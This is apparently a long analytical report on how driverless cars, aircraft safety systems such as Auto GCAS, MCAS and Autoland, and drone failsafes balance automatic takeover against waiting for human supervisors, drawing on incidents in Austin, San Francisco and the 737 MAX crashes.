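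Tesla gives its staff more power. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. The car must be stationary or nearly so before they take over, and the automated system has to grant them access. Tesla argues that this lets staff move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. This is remote driving under BSI's definitions, even though it is slow and brief.

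For remote assistance, the time a person takes to answer matters much more than the differences in latency that Markey's staff treat as a serious safety risk. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 3.5 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and in 5 seconds the same car covers 69 metres. The car therefore has to avoid collisions without help, as Waymo says its cars do.

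Latency matters more when the remote person is driving. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, the car would move 1.3 metres in that time, enough to hit someone standing just in front of it. Tesla checks connection quality before it accepts a command, but it did not tell the senator how long its delays are.

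None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative, since cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but the senator had also asked in what proportion of sessions a person changed the car's plan, which would show how much the cars depend on people.

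Staff numbers alone don't reveal it either. Waymo has more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, one agent can give 120 an hour, enough for each of the 43 cars to get one about every 21 minutes. That may be ample on an ordinary afternoon, when cars run into difficulty at different times, but it doesn't show what happens when hundreds of them meet the same difficulty at once.

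### The wrong answer in Austin

When the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 sent a query about the bus's signals, a remote agent wrongly answered "No."

It was daylight and the weather was clear. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four others had driven past the bus by the time the agent replied. The Waymo car followed them past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

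Waymo assures the public that its cars can refuse unsafe advice. The Markey report rightly argues that this incident casts doubt on that assurance, but the problem is broader than one faulty check. A car can test a suggested path against its own sensor data, which might show a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for testing the answer to a question it sent because its software was uncertain. If the software had been certain enough to reject the "No", the car might not have needed to send the question.

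The report also raises the possibility that the agent saw outdated information or lacked a US driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, so the concerns about staff in the Philippines don't apply. Latency is also an unlikely explanation, since a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when a car and a bus are both standing still. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw on the screen, how long the agent looked or why the agent answered "No".

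A company could guard against such mistakes by requiring two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Because both would look at the same pictures, they would often make the same mistake. If each were wrong once in 100 answers, both would therefore be wrong more often than the once in 10,000 expected if their errors were unrelated. The second check would also take staff time, which is scarce in an emergency. A safeguard that needs no extra staff is to have the car wait whenever its cameras detect flashing red lights on a large vehicle, whatever the agent replies. The car would sometimes wait needlessly behind a broken-down lorry, but a minute's delay does far less harm than hitting a child.

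The NTSB's account, published on 3 March 2026, is preliminary. The board is also examining similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case, on 25 March. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Its recommendations will not be binding on companies or regulators.

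The other incidents did not necessarily involve a remote agent. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a bus in September 2025, then drove around the front of it and along its left side, near children getting off. The document does not mention a remote agent. If the car moved off without human advice, advice from a competent person might have prevented the violation.

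Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software, but the school bus safety violations continued. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the new software.

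Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a record of the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, but reports in Atlanta depend on witnesses, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. His "back-of-the-envelope" calculation suggests that Waymo's cars had been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus rules.

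The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and the company refused. A temporary halt would have prevented violations during those hours, whether the fault lay with the car, the agent or the question put to the agent. It would also have deprived people of a service that, by Waymo's count, has 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo could have reduced that loss by avoiding only the streets with stopped buses, since some districts publish bus locations online.

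### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but sometimes a car first asked an agent to confirm that it could go. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) explains that the cars wait until an agent deals with the request.

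The afternoon's events come from Waymo's filing and from the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
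| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car later delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for a working fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher reports that a Waymo car is completely blocking a street near the fire |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold to Waymo about the car |
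| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

The requests did not have to rise far to cause long delays. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 agents each need 30 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, 50% more than the agents can handle, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for an agent.

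A waiting car doesn't usually send another request, which eventually limits the backlog, but by then much of the fleet is standing still. The stopped cars also add to the traffic, which creates more awkward situations for the cars still moving.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which, by the state's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but that figure appears to be a count of stops, not cars.

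Slow answers did not cause all these stops; some involved congestion or cars waiting behind other stationary vehicles, according to Waymo's filing. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. The automated system could evidently handle most of these junctions, so requiring permission did more harm than good in at least some cases where cars waited.

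Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted beyond the two-minute threshold. A car that waits at the kerb for two and a half minutes and one that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes each count as one stop, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm the fleet did.

The surge that was causing cars to get stuck also overloaded Waymo's hotline for emergency services, the usual way to get help with a badly placed car. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. One employee spent 53 minutes on a single call, most of it on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its answers.

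There had been a warning before the blackout that Waymo called a novel challenge. On 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor texted the company.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the problem an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline supports him, though even a prompt suspension would have left hundreds of cars on the streets, with dark junctions between them and their depots. Most of the city's reports date from after the suspension. Waymo would have had to act before the surge, for example at 15:00, when it already knew its own buildings had no power.

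Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as having lost power, which replaces hundreds of separate approvals with one decision by people who can see the extent of the outage. Waymo's cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as its director of product management says in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

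This should shorten the queue considerably, but it removes a check. Power often returns street by street, and a car with an outdated outage map might too readily treat a light it can't see properly as dark. The car would still stop before crossing, which limits the danger. Waymo also described a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but would not tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond.

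Robotaxis stopped on a similar scale in the Chinese city of Wuhan in 2026, with at least 100 affected. Waymo had far more cars than that in the San Francisco outage area, but 100 cars that stop together can still overwhelm a remote team, whether the cause is a power cut or a fault in the company's own system. If ten people were free and each needed three minutes to get a car moving, the last car would wait half an hour. Recovery would take longer if staff had to travel to the cars.

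### The Cruise car that pulled over

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car harmed someone by moving when it should have stayed still. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. California's Department of Motor Vehicles set out what followed when it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October:

1. The Cruise car braked hard, hit the woman and came to a complete stop with her underneath it.
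2. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road.
3. It dragged her about 6 metres, reached 11 km/h and stopped again.

At a constant 11 km/h, the car would have taken about two seconds to cover 6 metres. If it sped up and slowed down evenly, it took about four. An agent who needed a few seconds to understand the pictures could not have intervened in time once the car had begun to move.

According to Cruise's recall notice of November 2023, the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to leave the traffic lane, a common minimal risk manoeuvre. Pulling over is often right, because stopping in a lane exposes everybody nearby to following traffic. Here it was wrong, because the software hadn't detected that a person was trapped. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to make them stay put after a similar crash.

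The car followed a report rule, but an approval rule would have suited this decision better. Staying stopped in the lane for a few more seconds would have added a small risk of a collision from behind, whereas moving without looking underneath risked killing someone. A company can also tolerate a slow answer here, because few of its cars will have hit somebody at the same moment.

A later crash involving a Waymo car went differently. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also a preliminary account, reports that on 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, a car travelling at 27 km/h hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles. The car braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the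 side of the road.

That order of events gave a person time to find out what had happened before the car moved. But Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from an agent. It didn't explain in the letter how a car would first make sure nobody was underneath it. In Santa Monica the girl had already got up, so that case doesn't show whether a car can do this.

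### Who outranks whom

German law allows an autonomous vehicle to overrule its remote supervisor's instruction to go, but not an instruction to stop. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre that this "technical supervisor" specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which generally means stopping in the safest place it can find with its hazard lights on. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time.

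This is a sensible default, since a person who wants the vehicle to stop may have noticed a danger that its sensors missed. The rule would also limit the harm an impostor could do by ordering a vehicle to drive at someone. But the rule works only if the vehicle recognises the danger. A car that accepted the "No" in Austin might detect no danger in driving past the bus, in which case the rule would not make it refuse.

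The same section covers cases where the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. The vehicle must first put itself in a minimal risk condition, then propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough information to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve one. This keeps a person responsible for breaking the rule, but it can produce the same queue as in San Francisco if many vehicles meet the same obstacle.

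EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives its "remote intervention operator" a narrower role. Tesla's remote driving at up to 16 km/h would exceed that role. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may set off again only once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone, so the regulation doesn't always require a person to confirm it. Checks that misclassified a crash, as Cruise's software did, could also clear the vehicle to move.

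Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when nobody on board is in charge of a vehicle, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Making the company responsible suits the San Francisco case well, because no single agent or car was at fault for the queue. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Testing only one of them would have missed either the agent's wrong answer in Austin or the car's response to it.

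### How emergency crews move a stopped car

Police officers and firefighters often need a car to move when neither its software nor its company is responding. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through a microphone and loudspeaker on the outside of the car. If remote staff can't reposition it, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

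Each step takes time, and the last two require someone at the company to answer. Waymo knew of two cases during the blackout in which emergency crews moved its cars by hand, while the city recorded at least four. Both figures may be too low because crews had more urgent work than reporting each case. At the hearing, Waymo agreed with city officials that companies rely too much on emergency crews to clear stopped cars.

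In 2026, Texas introduced an authorisation scheme that requires operators of driverless commercial vehicles to give the authorities a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist while the vehicle is in service, how to tell whether the vehicle is driving itself, and how to remove it from the road and tow it safely. The rules let each company decide much of the method, so firefighters may have to follow different steps for each make of vehicle.

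Such a plan can still fail under pressure. Waymo already had a hotline in San Francisco and had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers worldwide, but the dispatchers still spent the evening on hold. A physical release that an authorised firefighter could use without calling the company would avoid the wait, but it would also make it easier for somebody else to take the car. Regulators could also require companies to answer calls within a set time and test them during a simulated outage, which would show whether they have enough staff without forcing them to publish the number.

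A California law, AB 1777, requires a company to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. During the blackout, a Waymo car was blocking the street near the fire 11 minutes after the city's first message. The new deadline should help with cars that can still drive, but it won't help with a car that is waiting for an agent's permission to cross a junction, unless the message also changes what the car may do without permission.

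### When stopping is the wrong default

Companies often describe stopping as the safe fallback, and for a single car on a quiet street it usually is. A stopped car can't run anybody over, other drivers can go round it, and a remote agent has time to think. In Austin, the car should have stayed stopped until the bus pulled in its stop arms.

On a level crossing or in the middle of a junction, however, moving a few metres may be much safer than waiting. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses contact with its remote staff can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. But when a car at a dark traffic light in San Francisco had a working connection and got no answer because every agent was busy, it waited. If it had treated a long silence from the agents like a lost connection, it could at least have looked for somewhere better to stop.

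For a car that has entered a junction, a reasonable rule would be to clear the junction slowly if the way is visibly free, then pull over and ask for help. After a collision with a person, the car should stay still until someone has established that nobody is trapped. Waiting in the lane is dangerous in both cases, but moving carries a substantial risk of dragging someone only in the second.

The harm from stopped cars can grow faster than their number. One stationary robotaxi on a two-lane street leaves a lane free, but two side by side can block the street to ambulances. A manufacturer that tests its stopping rule one car at a time will not observe this effect. During the blackout, stopped Waymo cars delayed seven of the city's public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes, as well as the fire crews and the ambulance.

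San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of each company's fleet, and to have companies test them in joint exercises with the city. The city has an earthquake in mind, which could cut power and phone networks at the same time, start fires and fill the roads with people trying to leave. Remote agents might then be unable to reach the cars, and each car would have to move out of the way of fire engines on its own.

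## Aircraft that take control from their pilots

Unlike a robotaxi, an aircraft can't stop where it is while someone works out what to do, so a system that takes over from its pilot must also steer it somewhere safe. Three such systems have public records. One pulls F-16 fighters up just before they would hit the ground. Another, MCAS, pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners because of faulty sensor readings, and 346 people died. The third, made by the avionics company Garmin, lands a small plane by itself in an emergency.

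### Pulling up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted under the force of a hard turn. These crashes, which aviators call controlled flight into terrain, cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that warnings didn't solve the problem because an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and frequent false alarms erode trust.

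The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of terrain heights and compares its predicted path with the terrain. The pilot keeps control until the last moment when the system could still avoid a crash. The system then levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

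The latest moment a pull-up can start depends on the aircraft's speed, its dive angle and how hard it can pull up. In a pull-up at n times the force of gravity, the aircraft's weight cancels about one g, so the flight path follows a circle of radius r = v²/((n − 1)g), where v is the speed and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. An aircraft levelling out from a dive at angle γ loses a height of r(1 − cos γ). The table applies this to an aircraft diving at 720 km/h over flat ground, ignoring the time needed to level its wings and build up to 5 g.

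| Dive angle | Height needed for the pull-up | Time left before impact at that height | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 0.4 s | 68 m |
| 30° | 137 m | 1.4 s | 287 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 2.9 s | 770 m |

The last column matters because the designers also had to find out when pilots would stop seeing a takeover as interference. In flight tests described by Lyons and colleagues, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety at that point. The ratings helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The designers used the results to set a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer object to a takeover and the last moment when one would still work. In Aviation Today (2018), the test pilot Flynn gives a figure of 1.5 seconds, based on extensive testing.

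With a budget of 1.5 seconds, pilots in the 30° dive would object to a takeover at 400 metres but accept one at 200 metres. A takeover at 100 metres would be too late. But 200 metres would be much too early in the 10° dive and too late in the 60° dive. No single height suits all three dives, although earlier designs had used height above the ground to define a nuisance takeover.

The waiting rule derived earlier favours a long wait here, so Auto GCAS can give the pilot nearly all the available time. For most of a dive, delay adds almost no risk, because the pull-up would work just as well a moment later. Then, within a second or so, the pull-up goes from almost certain to work to almost certain to fail.

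Waiting also makes the pilot's inaction more informative, because a conscious pilot who understood the situation would already have pulled up. Mark Skoog, who worked on the system at NASA, recalls in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that fighter pilots accepted this argument more readily than senior officers did. The pilots told him that if they had only a split second left, they had obviously misunderstood the situation and wanted the system to take over.

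### Why avoiding a crash comes last

Auto GCAS has three design priorities, in this order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions with the ground ranks last among the system's priorities. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that pilots will switch off a system that constantly interferes, and it will then protect nobody. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely. F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and according to Defence Blog, it also has an override function. The F-16's designers therefore had an even stronger reason than carmakers to avoid false takeovers, because under the coming US standard for emergency braking, most drivers won't be able to switch the braking off at driving speed.

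The pilot can also anticipate a takeover from two arrowheads on the head-up display, which move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will act. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the arrowheads helped them do this. However, a pilot could also use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than before, relying on the system as a routine aid, although the designers assumed that pilots would fly as they always had.

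Tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but it doesn't measure how often the system would pull up needlessly on ordinary missions. The best evidence on that point is indirect and comes from the test pilots, who told Lyons and colleagues that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

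The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The count is undated, so the total may have risen since. Fighter Sweep describes one case in which a student pilot lost control and dived from about 17,000 feet. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet (2,670 metres), when the aircraft was travelling at 652 knots. At that speed, the formula gives a height loss of about 1,400 metres for a pull-up from a 60° dive, so the margin was smaller than the altitude suggests. Saves like this are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, because a pilot who hasn't responded so close to the ground has very little time to recover unaided.

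### Small drones and light aircraft

NASA adapted the method to small drones, which can also fly into a hillside that their operators haven't noticed. In flights completed in May 2012, engineers used an Android smartphone app to help guide a research drone. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012), the drone repeatedly pulled up or turned sharply to avoid mountainous terrain. *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) describes the design and the flight tests.

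The turns are important because many aircraft can't pull up as hard as an F-16. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a plan for certifying the technology in light aircraft, notes that approved autopilots generally stay below 2 g. Supporting the aircraft's weight takes 1 g, which leaves 1 g to curve the path upwards, compared with 4 g in the F-16. At the same speed and dive angle, the pull-up therefore needs four times as much height and must begin earlier, when the pilot is more likely to have the situation under control. A system that can also turn may be able to wait longer, because a turn can sometimes avoid a ridge that the aircraft can no longer climb over.

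Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested NASA's version of the system for light aircraft. It protected the aircraft in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. They then ran the software on position records from more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s near Van Nuys airport in California. It would have taken over needlessly at least once in 34.05% of those flights. The recorded flights totalled just over 3,000 hours, so the software would have disturbed nearly one flight per hour of flying.

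Most of the needless activations happened close to an airport, often during training. A pilot practising an emergency landing descends much like a pilot who is about to crash. The software already suppressed activations near runways, but not reliably enough. A light aircraft therefore won't necessarily have as few false alarms as the F-16.

LeClair and colleagues apply the rule that doing no harm comes first by proposing separate limits for different kinds of failure. When an aircraft is cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains, the goal is no more than one needless activation in 1,000 flight hours. They would also allow the system to fail to clear terrain up to once in 1,000 hours. But the system should activate in a way that puts a safe aircraft at risk of a collision no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route.

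They also compare the overall risk with and without the system:

**risk ratio = (collisions it could not prevent + collisions it tried but failed to prevent + collisions it caused) / collisions without it**

If 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system, and it saves 80 but causes two other crashes, the ratio is (20 + 2)/100, or 0.22. Any ratio below 1 means fewer crashes in total. But the people in the two other crashes had been flying safely, and the ratio gives their deaths no extra weight. The separate, stricter limit on collisions that the system causes partly corrects for this.

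LeClair and colleagues base this concern on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Regulators learned from the crashes that preventing accidents isn't enough to justify a safety system, because the system may also cause accidents in aircraft that were flying safely.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

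The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one could trigger MCAS. The pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A broken sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the pilots do, so false takeovers could continue indefinitely.

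The table draws on NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which covers both crashes and the flight before the first one.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the previous flight of the same aircraft | About 20° | Countered several movements, then cut power to the stabiliser's motor and adjusted it by hand | Landed |
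| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | 59° | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then apparently cut the power and later restored it | All 157 people on board died |

The Lion Air 610 pilots repeatedly overrode MCAS, but each override lasted only until MCAS next moved the stabiliser. Errors also add up when corrections are incomplete. If pilots undo nine-tenths of each movement, after ten movements the stabiliser is out of position by one full movement. By contrast, speed control in a Level 2 car stays off after the driver brakes.

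MCAS also had a lasting override. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor from both the automatic system and the pilots' own electric switches, so the pilots could not get their electric control back without reconnecting MCAS too. On Ethiopian 302, the nose was already too far down when the crew used the cutout, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric inputs from the pilots, which suggests that the motor had power again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

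### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, two levels below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that the pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls. That assumption was based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The guidance quoted by the NTSB does not define "immediate" in seconds. On Ethiopian 302, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain first used his electric switches to correct the movement about three seconds after it stopped, or about 12 seconds after it began, although he may have pulled on the control column sooner.

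Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the broken sensor that could cause this movement, so the pilots didn't experience the fault's other effects, including a shaking control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the real flights, the crews had to deal with all of these at once. The shaking column was especially misleading because it warns of a stall, which pilots normally correct by lowering the nose, while MCAS was already pushing the nose too low.

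The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a fault might produce, and to develop better methods of checking how pilots respond. It also recommended displays that make the most urgent action clear. The board left analysis of the pilots' performance to the investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

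The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight used the cutout switches and landed safely, which shows that the procedure could work. But they went through several stabilizer movements before reaching for the switches, so their success doesn't support the original design's assumption of an immediate response.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to address its reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation. Air101 (2019) reported that MCAS would take readings from both sensors and would not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The redesign also limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so that pilots could counter it with the control column.

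Comparing the sensors would have kept MCAS off on all three flights, where the readings differed by 20 degrees or more. But the comparison can't show which of two disagreeing sensors is right, so MCAS also stays off when the higher reading is correct and the nose is too high. The redesign allows some missed takeovers to avoid false ones, much as Auto GCAS does.

### An automatic landing in Colorado

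Garmin's Autoland takes over the rest of the flight. According to Pulse Kenya's *For the first time a plane landed itself after midflight emergency* (2025), someone on board can start it with a button, or it starts automatically if it detects no pilot interaction or a loss of cabin pressure. It then chooses an airport based on fuel, weather and runway length, flies there and lands.

When an aircraft is on autopilot, a lack of pilot input is weak evidence of incapacitation, because a healthy pilot may have little reason to touch the controls. Cabin pressure is a useful signal because it doesn't depend on the pilot's behaviour. Lack of oxygen can also impair judgement before a pilot notices anything wrong, so a system that waited for pilots to stop responding could leave impaired pilots in control.

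Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), a Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that Autoland and a related emergency descent system engaged automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, where it landed safely.

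The pilots were conscious throughout and could have overridden the system. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they deliberately left it in control, which the operator called a "conservative judgment". Despite the article's title, Autoland may still have started automatically, because the crew's decision was to let it continue.

The pilots may well have been able to land the aircraft themselves, and in that sense the takeover was unnecessary. But they had just lost cabin pressure near high mountains, and Autoland left them free to monitor the flight and each other, so this was not simply a false takeover. An unneeded takeover does little harm when the people on board have time to decide whether to end it and are able to do so.

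The radio messages were a clearer failure. King Air Magazine quotes an automated broadcast that announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, so they had little way of knowing that the announcement of incapacitation was wrong. No harm was reported, but controllers expecting an automatic landing would have been poorly prepared if the pilots had taken over and headed elsewhere. Autoland could let pilots confirm that they are awake without switching it off, and could broadcast "emergency landing, crew status unknown" until they do.

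One successful landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but says little about how often it would fail or start needlessly.

### How long each system waits and how easily pilots can stop it

| System | Trigger | Delay | Authority | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A predicted collision with the ground | Until the last workable moment | A brief 5 g recovery | The pilot can override it or turn it off |
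| MCAS, original | A high reading from one sensor | No wait for the pilot, and a repeat five seconds after a correction | Repeated movements of the stabiliser | The electric switches work briefly, and the cutout lasts but disables those switches too |
| MCAS, redesigned | High readings from two sensors that agree | No repeat until the problem has been resolved | One limited movement | The pilot can counter it with the control column |
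| Autoland | A button, lack of pilot interaction or loss of cabin pressure | Depends on the trigger | The rest of the flight, including the landing | The pilots can take control back |

Waiting until the last workable moment suits Auto GCAS because its manoeuvre is short and its designers can calculate fairly accurately when it will be too late to start it. Autoland has no comparable moment, and its manoeuvre can take 20 minutes. Delay uses up fuel and may leave an impaired pilot in charge, so it makes more sense for Autoland to start early and let the pilots cancel.

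An override offers much less protection against a mistaken last-second takeover than against a mistaken Autoland. The King Air's pilots had many minutes to decide whether to leave Autoland on, but a pilot whose aircraft suddenly pulls up has only a second or two. LeClair and colleagues point out that in cloud or at night, the pilot would first have to check other instruments to tell whether the system had made a mistake. They still want a manual disconnect that returns control immediately, in case the system pulls up for no reason, but a disoriented pilot could use it to cancel a pull-up that was about to save the aircraft. Auto GCAS therefore depends more than Autoland on avoiding mistaken takeovers.

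## Drones that lose contact with their operator

A pilot in a cockpit can take the controls when an automatic system makes a mistake, but a drone's operator can do so only by radio. If the link breaks, the operator can no longer fly the drone or correct its mistakes. Until the link returns, the drone follows instructions chosen before take-off.

### What a silent radio can mean

The drone's flight computer has little evidence about why the messages stopped. The drone may have flown out of range or behind a hill, the operator's controller may have a flat battery, a wire to the drone's receiver may have come loose, or someone may be jamming the link. These causes call for different responses. If another transmitter has briefly drowned out the signal, waiting a few seconds is enough. Turning back may restore a link that a hill has blocked, but it won't repair a broken receiver.

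The computer can still measure the drone's position, height and remaining battery, and the time since contact was lost. Brief interference becomes a less likely cause with every second, so the failsafe runs on a timer. The waiting rule derived earlier also applies here, with h(t) now the rate at which lost links come back. But while a driver can still grab the wheel during an automatic stop, even an alert drone operator can't override the failsafe until the link returns.

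Some drones can't detect that they have lost contact with their operator. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, warns that some cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions after they lose contact. The autopilot then can't distinguish a lost link from a pilot holding the sticks still, so a drone that was climbing will keep climbing. The owner has to set the receiver to either stop sending signals when contact is lost or send a throttle value lower than the stick can normally produce. The autopilot treats any value below `FS_THR_VALUE` as a lost link.

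### Timers and settings

PX4, another open-source autopilot, uses separate timers for the pilot's sticks and the data link to a ground station, such as a laptop. The table lists the defaults from PX4's *Parameter Reference*.

| What the setting controls | Parameter | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from the sticks before the link counts as lost | `COM_RC_LOSS_T` | 0.5 s | 0–35 s |
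| Silence from the ground station before the link counts as lost | `COM_DL_LOSS_T` | 10 s | 5–300 s |
| The same for a link with long delays | `COM_HLDL_LOSS_T` | 120 s | 60–3,600 s |
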